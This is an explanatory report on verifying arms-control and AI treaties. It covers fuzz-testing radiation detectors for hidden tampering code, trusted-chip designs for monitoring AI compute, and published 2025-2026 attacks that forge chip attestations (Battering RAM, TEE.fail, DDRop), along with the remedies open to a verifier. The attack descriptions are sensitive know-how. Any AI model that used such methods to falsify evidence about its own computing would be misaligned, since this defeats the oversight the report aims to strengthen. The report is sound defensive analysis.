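where J is the number of channels and the sum runs over all of them. If only chance is at work, the result should be close to 1. Suppose tampering adds 10 percent to the counts. In a channel that should have 100 counts, the expected contribution rises from 1 to about 1.5. In a channel that should have 1,000, it rises to about 5.8. A stronger source or a longer measurement therefore makes small changes easier to find.

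The first demonstration assumed that the host state had secretly removed a tenth of the nuclear material from a warhead. Hidden code compensated by duplicating 10 percent of the detector's counts, but only between 2 and 3 pm on the day of the inspection. The researchers made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each with a harmless test source, setting the detector's clock to random times between 1 and 4 pm. About a third of the measurements fell within the window and triggered the code. With tampering, 38 of the 100 results exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none without it.

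In the second, the hidden code adjusted the total count whenever it differed from what a genuine warhead would produce. Unusual settings changed the count, which triggered the code, and 70 of the 100 results raised an alarm. This time the researchers had to set the threshold at 4, probably because changes in the surroundings had affected the detector. The untampered detector still raised one false alarm, possibly because it had just started up.

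The method works only if the random tests trigger the hidden code. If the code is active under a fraction f of the conditions tested, the chance that N tests will trigger it is 1 − (1 − f)^N. For code that runs one hour a week, 100 tests at random times have a 45 percent chance. Inspectors can improve the odds by concentrating their tests on the hours when the real measurements took place. But if the code runs only when the detector measures weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, tests with another source will never trigger it. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that inspectors may need to test with uranium and plutonium, which would be harder to arrange.

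The researchers also ran both sequences in the same place within a few hours. The agency might have to compare results recorded months apart, in rooms at different temperatures, and those differences could cause false alarms. A higher threshold would prevent some of them but would also hide small changes.

### Detectors without a baseline

Inspectors have no trusted earlier results to compare against if a detector has already spent years in a host state's building, or if they think of a new test after sending it out. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) tried comparing the suspect detector with a "golden copy", a similar detector that has never left the inspectors' laboratory.

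The researchers used three sodium iodide detectors, two from one manufacturer and one from another. One dated from 1985 or earlier. The hidden code ran only on Sundays and duplicated half the counts. The researchers again took 100 measurements with each detector, setting the clock to random times over the previous week, so about one in seven should have fallen on a Sunday.

Untampered detectors differed so much that pairs of them typically scored between 3 and 15, so the earlier threshold of 2 would have wrongly flagged them as tampered with. The tampering became clear only when Li and colleagues plotted the scores against pulse width, one of the settings. The untampered results then formed a curve, and the tampered ones lay well above it, even for detectors of different makes and ages.

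The result is encouraging, but the test was small and fairly easy. Duplicating half of the counts is a much cruder change than duplicating a tenth, and Li and colleagues did not establish how small a change they could detect. They also picked out the tampered results by eye, whereas an inspectorate would need an agreed rule for raising an alarm. Even then, an alarm would not prove cheating, because damage or wear could have the same effect as tampering.

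This method also finds intermittent tampering more easily than permanent tampering. The Sunday results stood out because the same detector behaved normally on the other six days. If a state made a small, permanent change before the first comparison, the whole curve could shift, and inspectors might mistake the shift for an ordinary difference between two detectors. Comparing the suspect detector with several trusted ones would help by showing inspectors how much untampered detectors normally differ.

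Inspectors also need to test a detector before the host state can undo any tampering. Vavrek and colleagues warn that hidden code might delete itself after the real measurement, so a detector may pass a later test even though it gave false readings.

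## 2023 to 2026: AI verification plans based on trusted chips, and attacks on such chips

Since 2023, researchers have been working out how governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI, and many of their plans rely on AI chips to provide the evidence. Chips are easier to track than software because the most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips running for months, and in 2023 only three companies made the most advanced chips. A trusted chip would be like a seal that also recorded what happened inside the container.

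No AI verification regime based on trusted chips operates as of December 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures for how much computing they used, and had no independent technical way to check them. Cloud customers already use commercial attestation to check that a provider's servers are running the right software, and several verification plans would build on it. But in 2025 researchers showed that they could forge attestations with equipment costing less than $1,000.

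In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development could be no harder than the verification problems that nuclear treaties had managed. States would first need to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing each other's secrets, and to build an initial, incomplete verification system that they could extend quickly if the political will arose.

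### What a verifier would check

Most plans would check where chips are, how much computing they do and which models they run. Some would also make a chip stop working without a current licence.

| Question | Evidence | What must stay secret | What must stay intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | A signed reply to a timed message | The chip's private key | The link between the key and that chip |
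| How much computing has it done? | A signed count of operations | The chip's private key | The counter and the firmware that reads it |
| Which model did it run? | Signed fingerprints of the software, model and data | The chip's private key | The protected environment that computes the fingerprints |
| May it run at all? | A licence signed by an authority | The authority's private key | The circuits that check the licence |

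To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number and times the signed reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Forwarding the message to a more distant chip would only delay the reply. But the timing locates the signing key, which may not be in the chip. If a smuggler copied the key to an ordinary computer in a permitted country, that computer could answer while the chip was used elsewhere. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen timing servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

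Counting operations matters because some rules apply only above a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach that total in about 29 days. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that could track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed designs against a determined cheat. A developer who altered the firmware to halve every count could train for 58 days while reporting only 29 days' worth of operations.

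Attestation could help show which model a chip ran. In principle, it could also let a developer prove that a model had passed a required safety test without handing the model over. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system that attests to properties of large models, using Intel processors and Nvidia chips. It assumes that the hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, such as swapping one chip for another. These limits are normal in cloud computing, but they leave out much of what a state could do in its own data centre.

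Another early plan, which Ansari attributes to Shavit, would have chips regularly save fingerprints of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine the records of randomly chosen chips. If a country secretly used 5,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for a forbidden training run, examining 45 chips would give a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the 5,000. Sampling works well because large training runs need many chips, whereas a country might get enough plutonium for a weapon from a few containers. But examining even all 100,000 chips would not help if the country can forge their records.

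The most important secret in a licensing plan is the licensing authority's private key, which is kept off the chip. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that would put about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would check licences independently and could stop the chip from working. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would together take up 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defences against electrical attacks. An attacker who stole the private key could forge licences that every chip would accept, and so would not need to attack the blocks. Chip makers may also refuse to build such controls. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

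### Resisting tampering or revealing it

The most ambitious proposal for a trusted chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In the version by Petrie and colleagues that Ansari summarises, a second processor sits beside the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The IAEA's EOSS seal already erases its keys when someone opens its housing, but a FlexHEG would also have to interpret and record the work of one of the world's most complicated chips.

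The rules are flexible, so the second processor could count operations, record which data a model had trained on, or show that a developer had not carried out some forbidden operation. Its designers recommend open-source components so that rival governments could inspect the design. They also suggest that certain uses require approval from a majority of a group of governments, or from all of them, so that no single country could switch off another's chips.

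Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant would work, but they concede that "early versions may need to compromise on security" and that reaching a high standard of physical protection could take several years. Putting all the protection in one enclosure makes it easier to strengthen, but one successful break-in then defeats all of it. Ansari adds that nobody has published a figure for how much the second processor would slow down the AI chip. The technology could also be slow to arrive. For on-chip metering, one of the functions a FlexHEG would perform, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total.

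Ansari argues for "tamper-evident assurance" like the IAEA's, a less demanding standard than absolute tamper-proofing. What the hardware must do depends on the adversary. A company trying to avoid licence fees would mostly attack the software, and existing protections could in principle stop it. A well-funded criminal or private group might make selective physical attacks with commercial tools. For both, the hardware needs only to make cheating more expensive than complying. A state could open chips in a specialised laboratory and edit their circuits, so the hardware should at least ensure that inspectors can later find evidence of the tampering. Ansari thinks even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips, and considers a hidden weakness inserted at the factory more dangerous because it would affect an entire production run.

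Separating adversaries in this way is sensible, and a breakable chip could still be useful if breaking it always left a trace. But the history of seals gives little reason to think that evidence of tampering is easier to guarantee than resistance to it. The Los Alamos team defeated all 244 seal designs it tested, even though the seals only had to reveal tampering. A state with its own data centre would have as much time to hide the evidence as a state with a sealed container. The IAEA's assurance also depends on being able to measure the material again, and a tamper-evident chip would not by itself provide an equivalent check.

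### Plans that rely less on the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that a compromised chip need not defeat the whole regime. The study, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, draws on 18 interviews with experts and covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. One layer is security features in the chips. Two use separate equipment: network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

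The layers have to check both whether declared work follows the rules and whether anyone is doing undeclared work, at a known data centre or a hidden one. Trusted chips mainly help with the declared work. They provide no information about a building full of unregistered chips, much as seals gave no warning of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might find such a building.

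Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent" and think that each, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. For example, if power sensors showed that a data centre was using enough electricity for twice the computing its chips reported, the verifier would have a reason to investigate even if every signature was valid. But the layers are not fully independent, because taps and sensors also contain electronics, and a state might be able to attack their keys in the same way as the chips' keys. Testimony doesn't rely on keys, but it requires staff who are willing to speak, and Johnston and Maerli had pointed out that employees who help their own government cheat are following orders.

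The technical layers are also not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around both the chips' security features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. The layers based on people, which do not involve trusted chips, could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, goes further and designs a system in which the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, and assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies are cheating together. In such a case, Cankaya argues, neither side can trust any digital chip that it did not make itself, even after inspecting it. The system would work roughly as follows:

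1. Network taps record the data going in and out of the AI servers. The verifier receives only a signed fingerprint of each record, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change to them.
2. The data centre's owner keeps the full records.
3. The verifier chooses some records at random, and the owner has to produce them in a secure room with no outside connection.
4. Computers in the room repeat the recorded work and check that the results match. Only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the model was on a permitted list, leaves the room.

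Computers from different suppliers would do the important calculations and compare the results. The verifier would rely on its own machines for an accurate answer, and the owner on its own controls to keep secrets from leaking. This problem is close to the "Fundamental Dilemma" that Johnston's team had tried to solve with the Town Crier.

With random checks, the system also does not have to catch everything. Suppose the verifier repeats one job in 200. A single forbidden job would have only a 0.5 percent chance of being selected, but a state that ran 1,000 of them would have a more than 99 percent chance of having at least one selected. Cankaya reasons that a state must succeed every time to keep its cheating secret. The state could rehearse its attacks on copies of the equipment, as it could with seals, but it would have to get past all the layers at once.

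This plan has a practical advantage over FlexHEGs because states could add the equipment to existing data centres. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. But the plan replaces trust in chips with physical security, so someone would have to watch continuously who enters the data centre, what they touch and whether the cables stay in place. This would be far more intrusive than IAEA inspections, which take place a few times a year at most facilities. Cankaya treats seals as a useful extra and does not expect full protection against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. Cankaya also acknowledges that the two sides would need a way to tell cheating from a malfunction, and asks specialists to point out mistakes in the paper, which is a working draft.

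### The attacks of 2025

Trusted execution environments, the protected environments in today's servers, are the closest existing technology to the trusted chips in these plans. They are supposed to hide data and programs from everyone else with access to the machine, including its owner, and to produce the attestation that a remote customer checks. Intel sells two versions, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one, SEV-SNP.

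In September 2025 a team from KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities disclosed Battering RAM, an attack on SGX and SEV-SNP. It broke AMD's attestation on fully updated machines and exposed data that SGX was protecting. According to KU Leuven, the attack used a device costing less than 50 euros and could be carried out "without leaving any trace". The attacker needed only brief access to the server. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the researchers had told Intel and AMD in February and had confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness. A year earlier, the companies had fixed a similar weakness, BadRAM, with updates.

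Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed a separate attack, WireTap, which could obtain the keys that SGX uses for attestation. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the devices for the two attacks at between $50 and $1,000. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

That hope lasted a few weeks, until the American team disclosed TEE.fail in October, an attack that worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory and affected SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as trusted. With such a key, they could sign false reports for a computer that had no protection. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built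 theirs for under $1,000 using second-hand parts, and considered it within reach of a hobbyist.

These prices are similar to those of the Los Alamos seal attacks, and they also exclude the time and skill that went into developing the attack. Devising TEE.fail was much harder than learning to defeat a typical seal, but once somebody has published such an attack, others can repeat it cheaply.

The attacks exploited a compromise the designers had knowingly made. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel chose weaker encryption for servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte. Protecting only 512 megabytes would be of little use for a large AI model, so a verification regime would face the same choice between stronger protection and enough memory.

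### Nvidia's attestation

Most AI computing runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, and Nvidia's have their own protected mode and attestation. But a GPU in this mode has to work with a protected Intel or AMD processor, which *C8s* (2026) describes as the "attestation trust anchor". An attacker who breaks that processor can therefore undermine the evidence about the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues ran AI programs on a GPU with no protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation. They also took a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in one computer and presented it as if it came from another. For an AI verifier, receiving that attestation would be like receiving an authentic photograph of an intact seal on a different container. They did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia chip.

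Genuine reports from the wrong machine are a wider problem. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation does not show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that uses attestation to set up secure connections. An attacker could let a customer verify a sound server, then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

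Nvidia has meanwhile extended its protection. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support several GPUs working together, which made it unsuitable for large training runs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that also encrypted the links between GPUs. Encrypting these links removes an important practical obstacle to using attestation for AI verification, but the system still combined Nvidia's attestation report with one from Intel's TDX, which TEE.fail had broken.

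### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results, but replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because such attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position.

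Intel (2025) responded more fully to the two earlier attacks. It had explained in 2021 that its memory encryption offered only limited protection against someone with physical access. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional setting on newer processors that offered more protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how well the machines they relied on were physically protected.

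This is a fair reply to a bank that rents servers from a cloud company, because the company has guards and a reputation to protect. It does not help a treaty verifier, because the suspected cheat is the owner of the building. Johnston and Maerli made the same complaint about the American seals that the IAEA adopted. An AI regime that adopted commercial attestation unchanged would repeat that mistake, even though this time the manufacturers have said in writing that the product is unsuitable. A RAND report that Ansari quotes also warned that existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

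### New attacks in 2026

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) lists parts costing $159, excluding research and assembly. The attacker must control the server's software and visit once, briefly, to install a device. A host state would have this control and physical access at any time. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier DDR5 attacks were easier to notice because they had to slow the server's memory down, while DDRop runs at full speed.

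On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues made a machine running software of their choice pass attestation as a trusted one, even with the stricter of Intel's two protection settings, the kind Intel had recommended after Battering RAM. The processor used its genuine key to sign a false statement, much as an electronic seal would if someone had fooled its sensor. Because the key never leaked, a verifier that looked only for stolen keys would miss the attack.

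Another attack from the same month needed no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls a server's software can read and alter the data that SEV-SNP protects and forge valid attestation reports. A later attack, *SKYFALL*, leaks data from AMD's protected environments, and AMD gave it an official vulnerability number. Manufacturers promise to prevent software attacks like these, and updates can often fix the flaws they exploit. In August, for example, Intel (2026) released firmware updates for several flaws in TDX. But customers have to install the updates, and *SGX.fail* found that products relying on SGX failed to meet their security goals, presumably because updates were slow and complicated. A host state that wanted to cheat might choose not to install the updates.

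Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that AMD was building physical protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. This might make it harder to open a chip and probe its circuits, but the Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop attacks did not require opening the processor.

### One key, a shared key or a broken signature method

How badly a break would damage a verification regime depends on what the attacker has obtained.

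| Failure | Chips affected | Can software repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracts one chip's key | One, until the attacker repeats the attack | The verifier can stop accepting that key, but an update may not protect the others |
| A shared key leaks | Every chip that holds the key or relies on it | Yes, if the chips can accept a new key |
| Someone breaks the signature method | Every chip that uses it, from every manufacturer | Only if the chips can change methods, and safely only before the break |

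TEE.fail belongs in the first row because each Intel machine has its own key. If the verifier does not keep count, a cheat could still use one key to sign reports for hundreds of machines. If the verifier requires every machine to report under a different identity, the cheat would need a separate key for each false machine.

A state might well be able to extract the keys from thousands of servers. Ansari's argument that attacks on individual chips do not scale is convincing for attacks in which a laboratory edits circuits one chip at a time, but less so for a method that costs under $1,000 and leaves the chip closed. Suppose a trained technician needed two hours for each server. Extracting the keys from 10,000 servers would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. The technique would then be a class break, even though each key was unique. Intel told Chuang and colleagues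 that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, so software would not solve the problem. The verifier could reject keys it knew were stolen, but it could not identify them from their signatures, which would be as valid as before the theft.

A shared key makes an attack much easier. The American team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network worth $57 million, whose computers all kept the same master key in protected environments. The team obtained the key for the whole network by breaking into one computer. An AI regime would be just as exposed if every chip held the same secret. A leak of the key a manufacturer uses to vouch for its chips would be worse in one way, because the thief could issue valid certificates for chips that never existed.

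Software can replace a shared key, provided the new one goes only to machines that are still trustworthy, but anything the old key has already exposed stays exposed. Software cannot replace a key that the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware. In Petrie's licensing design, the authority's public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so if the matching private key leaked, those chips would keep accepting forged licences for as long as they worked.

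The third case requires no physical access to a chip. Today's common signature methods depend on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve it and calculate a chip's private key from its public one. Signatures would then no longer prove the identity of any chip that used the method. The car transponders that researchers defeated in 2005 were an early, smaller example of this shared weakness, since they all used the same weak cipher.

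Newer signature methods should resist quantum computers, but old chips may be unable to use them. Nvidia fixes each GPU's identity in the hardware, and Petrie's security blocks use circuits built for one particular method. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group cited by Ansari, warns that owners have to replace hardware if a method built into it becomes obsolete. Intel (2026) says in its platform security report that it was the first processor maker to put "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography" into its products. That would protect a combined attestation only if the GPU beside the Intel processor also used a newer method.

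Before a signature method is broken, a chip can use its old key to sign a new one. Afterwards, anyone can forge the old signature, so a remote verifier cannot tell a genuine chip from an impostor requesting a new key. Software updates have the same problem, because a chip checks an update's signature before installing it, and an attacker who could forge that signature could install their own firmware.

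## What an AI verification regime can do when its trusted chips prove breakable

Suppose two rival governments have agreed that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^25 operations without the other's approval. One, the host state, has declared a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The other, the verifier, has received attestations from those chips for 18 months and found nothing wrong. Then a university team publishes a cheap way to forge the attestations.

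The discovery does not show that the host state has cheated. But 10,000 chips need about 29 days to reach the limit, so the centre could have completed 18 forbidden training runs since the attestations began.

Baker and colleagues list four remedies for a flaw in verification hardware: patching it, revoking its keys, no longer using it, or verifying by other means. They do not put these in order, but the IAEA's procedure for a failed seal suggests one. The agency checks its other measures, freezes the material, measures it again and reports what it cannot conclude. In a data centre, the equivalent steps would be tracing the damage, saving records, guarding the building, re-checking some of the work, repairing the chips, and reporting what can no longer be established. This order is inferred from nuclear practice, and no AI regime has tried it. The methods and most of the cost estimates come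 from AI researchers' proposals.

### Tracing the damage

The verifier first needs to know which of its past evidence depended on the broken attestations. Suppose it also had power meters and recorders that took fingerprints of the data entering and leaving the servers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the attestations had a 0.7 chance of revealing a forbidden run, the recorders 0.6 and the meters 0.5. If the three layers were independent, there would be a 0.94 chance that at least one revealed the run.

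Without the attestations, the chance of detecting a forbidden run falls to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80. But if the recorders signed their fingerprints with keys held in the same kind of chip, the host state could have forged those too. That would leave only the power meters, with a 0.50 chance of detection, and the risk of missing a forbidden run would have risen from 6 percent to 50 percent. The verifier therefore urgently needs to know where the recorders kept their keys.

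Even 0.50 may be too high for power meters. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but only where nobody was trying to hide it. Researchers have not systematically tested such software against disguised training, and no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detection by power use alone.

The verifier also has to decide how far back the doubt extends. Starting from the date the weakness was published is too late, because others may have known of it earlier. The Battering RAM researchers, for example, told Intel and AMD about their attack seven months before publishing it. If the weakness was already in the chips when the host state installed them, the doubt extends back to the last check that did not rely on attestation. For a nuclear container, that would be the last measurement of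 its contents, and for the data centre, it might be the inspectors' first count of the chips.

Tracing the damage takes mainly staff time and reveals little about the host state's work. None of the AI proposals estimates how long it would take. A regime could probably finish in days if it had kept a list of which devices held which keys. Otherwise, it would have to reconstruct the list.

### Saving the records

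Under Cankaya's plan, the host state keeps the full records, so the verifier's first request should be that it delete nothing.

Fingerprints that the verifier received before the chips were broken keep some of their value. The host state may have sent fingerprints of false records, but it can no longer change those records without creating a mismatch with the fingerprints. Cankaya points out that the verifier can re-examine old records with newer software, so a forger would have had to anticipate tests that did not yet exist.

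Keeping the records is cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' inputs to a large model and its outputs for a month adds about 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model. On the same assumptions, storing them for 18 months would add about a third of a percent. Recording all traffic between servers is much harder. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single recorder would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it could keep only samples.

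Privacy is a reason to delete users' data sooner, since it may include medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that a regime might keep the data for only a few days if nothing looks wrong. A regime that had done so would already have deleted almost all the data from the 18 months.

Staff are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues argue that anyone who tampers with chips creates potential witnesses, and suggest that relevant staff regularly visit an office the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more doubtful, because a host state could keep witnesses away from the verifier or use only people it trusts. There might also be few witnesses. If each server holds eight accelerators, the centre has 1,250 servers, and one technician spending two hours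 on each could tamper with all of them in about 15 months. Interviews are worth holding because they need no new equipment, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence of compliance.

The verifier could also remove a random sample of chips for examination, as Johnston's team recommended for seals. Signs of tampering would be important evidence, but a chip without them could still have been compromised, because some attacks, such as Battering RAM, can leave no signs.

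### Guarding the building

Old records help verify activity over the past 18 months, but the host state could start a forbidden run tomorrow. Switching the chips off is the surest way to prevent this, though Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price they use elsewhere, pausing 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day, or about $14 million a month. The host state would bear that loss even though nobody had shown that it had done anything wrong.

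A milder stopgap would be to leave the chips running but disconnect the fast links between groups of them. Ordinary users could still get answers from existing models, but training a very large new one would become much harder. Harack and colleagues cite a study suggesting that such arrangements could make a forbidden run about a hundred times as expensive. Disconnecting the links reveals almost nothing about the host state's work, but it also hampers legitimate training. It may not work for long, because research cited by Ansari shows that large-scale training can now manage with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips.

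In the meantime, inspectors can count the hardware. Harack and colleagues think this would be far less sensitive than many nuclear inspections, because a visitor to a data centre sees little besides the layout, machines and cables. They think frequently re-inspecting the world's millions of AI chips is infeasible, but a single centre is manageable. If each server took 20 minutes, five inspectors could check 1,250 in about two weeks.

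They would need a list to check against. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes confidential inventories of data-centre hardware, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants give the IAEA. Krawec rates the feasibility as low for now because no central authority can demand the lists, but an agreement like the one in this example could create one.

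The verifier should also clear the machines before monitoring resumes, since a forbidden model might still be in their memory. Cankaya describes filling all the memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces back. A machine that had secretly kept a model would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would delay its replies. Clearing a group of servers would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for drives. The method is still experimental, and it cannot detect whether the host state has already copied the model to another building.

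After that, the centre would need guards, cameras and new recorders whose keys do not depend on the broken chips. The centre's chips cost $300 million at $30,000 per accelerator, the 2023 price that Baker and colleagues use. Cankaya's cost limit is therefore $30 million (10 percent), or ideally $3 million (1 percent).

Cankaya hopes for installation within weeks or months, but nobody yet sells the equipment as a complete product. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. To respond within weeks, a regime would therefore need tested spare equipment in storage before its trusted chips were broken.

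Recorders also cannot capture or read all traffic. Baker and colleagues explain that recording the traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced and secret components, so most recorders would be placed further from the chips and capture less. Recorders also cannot read encrypted data, so the host state would have to share the decryption keys inside a secure room or turn the encryption off. Either would reduce its protection against spies.

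Enclosures around the server racks could make tampering harder, and inspectors could open a random sample to look for damage. The defeat of nuclear seals is a reason not to rely on enclosures alone. Guards would limit how long anyone is alone with a rack, but this is the most intrusive step because foreign personnel would have to watch the building day and night.

### Re-checking a sample of the work

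The verifier can repeat some of the recorded computing, which is the nearest equivalent to re-measuring uranium. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model. The verifier can choose two consecutive copies at random, start from the earlier one, repeat the recorded steps and see whether the result matches the later one. For a model already in use, the verifier can repeat randomly chosen requests and compare the answers with the original ones.

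A larger data centre does not require a larger sample. By Cankaya's figures, if 300 randomly chosen pieces of work all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the records are false. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks. As with nuclear samples, this assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

A false record might still pass. Baker and colleagues distinguish between showing that the recorded steps produce the recorded result and showing that it is infeasible to produce such a record without doing the work. The second is harder. A cheat could join pieces of different training runs into one false history, and every piece would check out except where two runs meet. If a history had 1,000 pieces and one false join, checking 30 pieces would have only a 3 percent chance of finding it. A quick test of every piece,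 such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's internal numbers, would be more effective than thoroughly checking a few.

Honest work can also fail to match when recomputed, because AI chips round their calculations and the rounding depends on details such as chip type, software version and how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya says that recording these details makes it possible to reproduce the calculation exactly, even on different hardware. If the host state did not record them at the time, some innocent work may look suspicious.

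The verifier needs computers it can trust for these checks, so it should not use the broken chips just because of their own attestations. Cankaya suggests having a powerful but untrusted machine repeat the work without telling it the expected answer, so that it cannot fake a match. A small, simple computer that the verifier trusts then compares the answers.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret data in it, would avoid the need for trusted hardware. These proofs are very slow to produce, but proving only a sample of the calculations makes the technique practical. In a demonstration that Cankaya cites, one graphics processor took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so 100 processors could produce 300 proofs in about 40 minutes. By Cankaya's scaling estimate, the same number of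 proofs for a model a hundred times larger would take nearly seven hours. The proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' exact rounding, and the demonstration covered running a model, not training one.

None of these checks can find work that the host state left out of its records. To find it, the verifier has to compare the recorded work with what the centre could have done. A forbidden run would have used 29 of about 547 days, or 5.3 percent of the centre's capacity, so the records would have to account for about 95 percent of the capacity before the verifier could rule out a single forbidden run. Accounting for that much would be very hard. Baker and colleagues report that chips may use anything from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of their theoretical speed, depending on the task, and that power readings do not translate simply into a number of operations.

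### Repair or replacement

Repairs come late in the sequence because they can destroy evidence. Replacing a chip's software may erase signs that someone altered it, so inspectors should copy what they need first.

The manufacturer can often fix a software flaw with an update, at little cost and without a visit to the centre. But the verifier cannot use the old attestations to confirm that the update was installed, since the host state could forge those too. Inspectors might have to install the update and issue new keys themselves. They could do this while counting the servers, which would add to the two weeks but save a second visit.

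Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers usually cannot correct hardware flaws after making the chips. Replacing all 10,000 accelerators would cost $300 million at the 2023 price. If an agreement covered four million chips, roughly the number of data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023, replacing them would cost $120 billion. A better chip might not exist yet, since some of the proposed protections are still years away.

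For this data centre, guarding the existing chips would probably make more sense than replacing them. Installing a monitoring system within Cankaya's limits would cost at most a tenth as much as replacement, although guards would be an added yearly expense. The host state could move to better chips when it next upgraded. If the flaw were in the ordinary processors that work alongside the accelerators, as in the TEE.fail attack, replacing only those processors might also be affordable. Meanwhile, the verifier could buy a few secure machines for its own checks, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

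Replacing the chips also creates a problem that replacing seals does not, because discarded accelerators can still train models. The host state could use them to build a second, undeclared data centre unless inspectors watched it destroy them or kept track of them.

### What nobody can now establish

An AI verifier should be as specific about the limits of its knowledge as the IAEA was in its January 2026 warning about Iran. If the recorders' keys were separate from the chips' keys, its statement about the data centre might look like this:

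| Question | Remaining evidence | What the verifier could state |
|---|---|---|
| Are all 10,000 chips in the building? | A physical count | Yes, on the date of the count |
| Is the centre now doing only declared work? | Guards, new recorders and sample checks | Probably, from the date the new system started |
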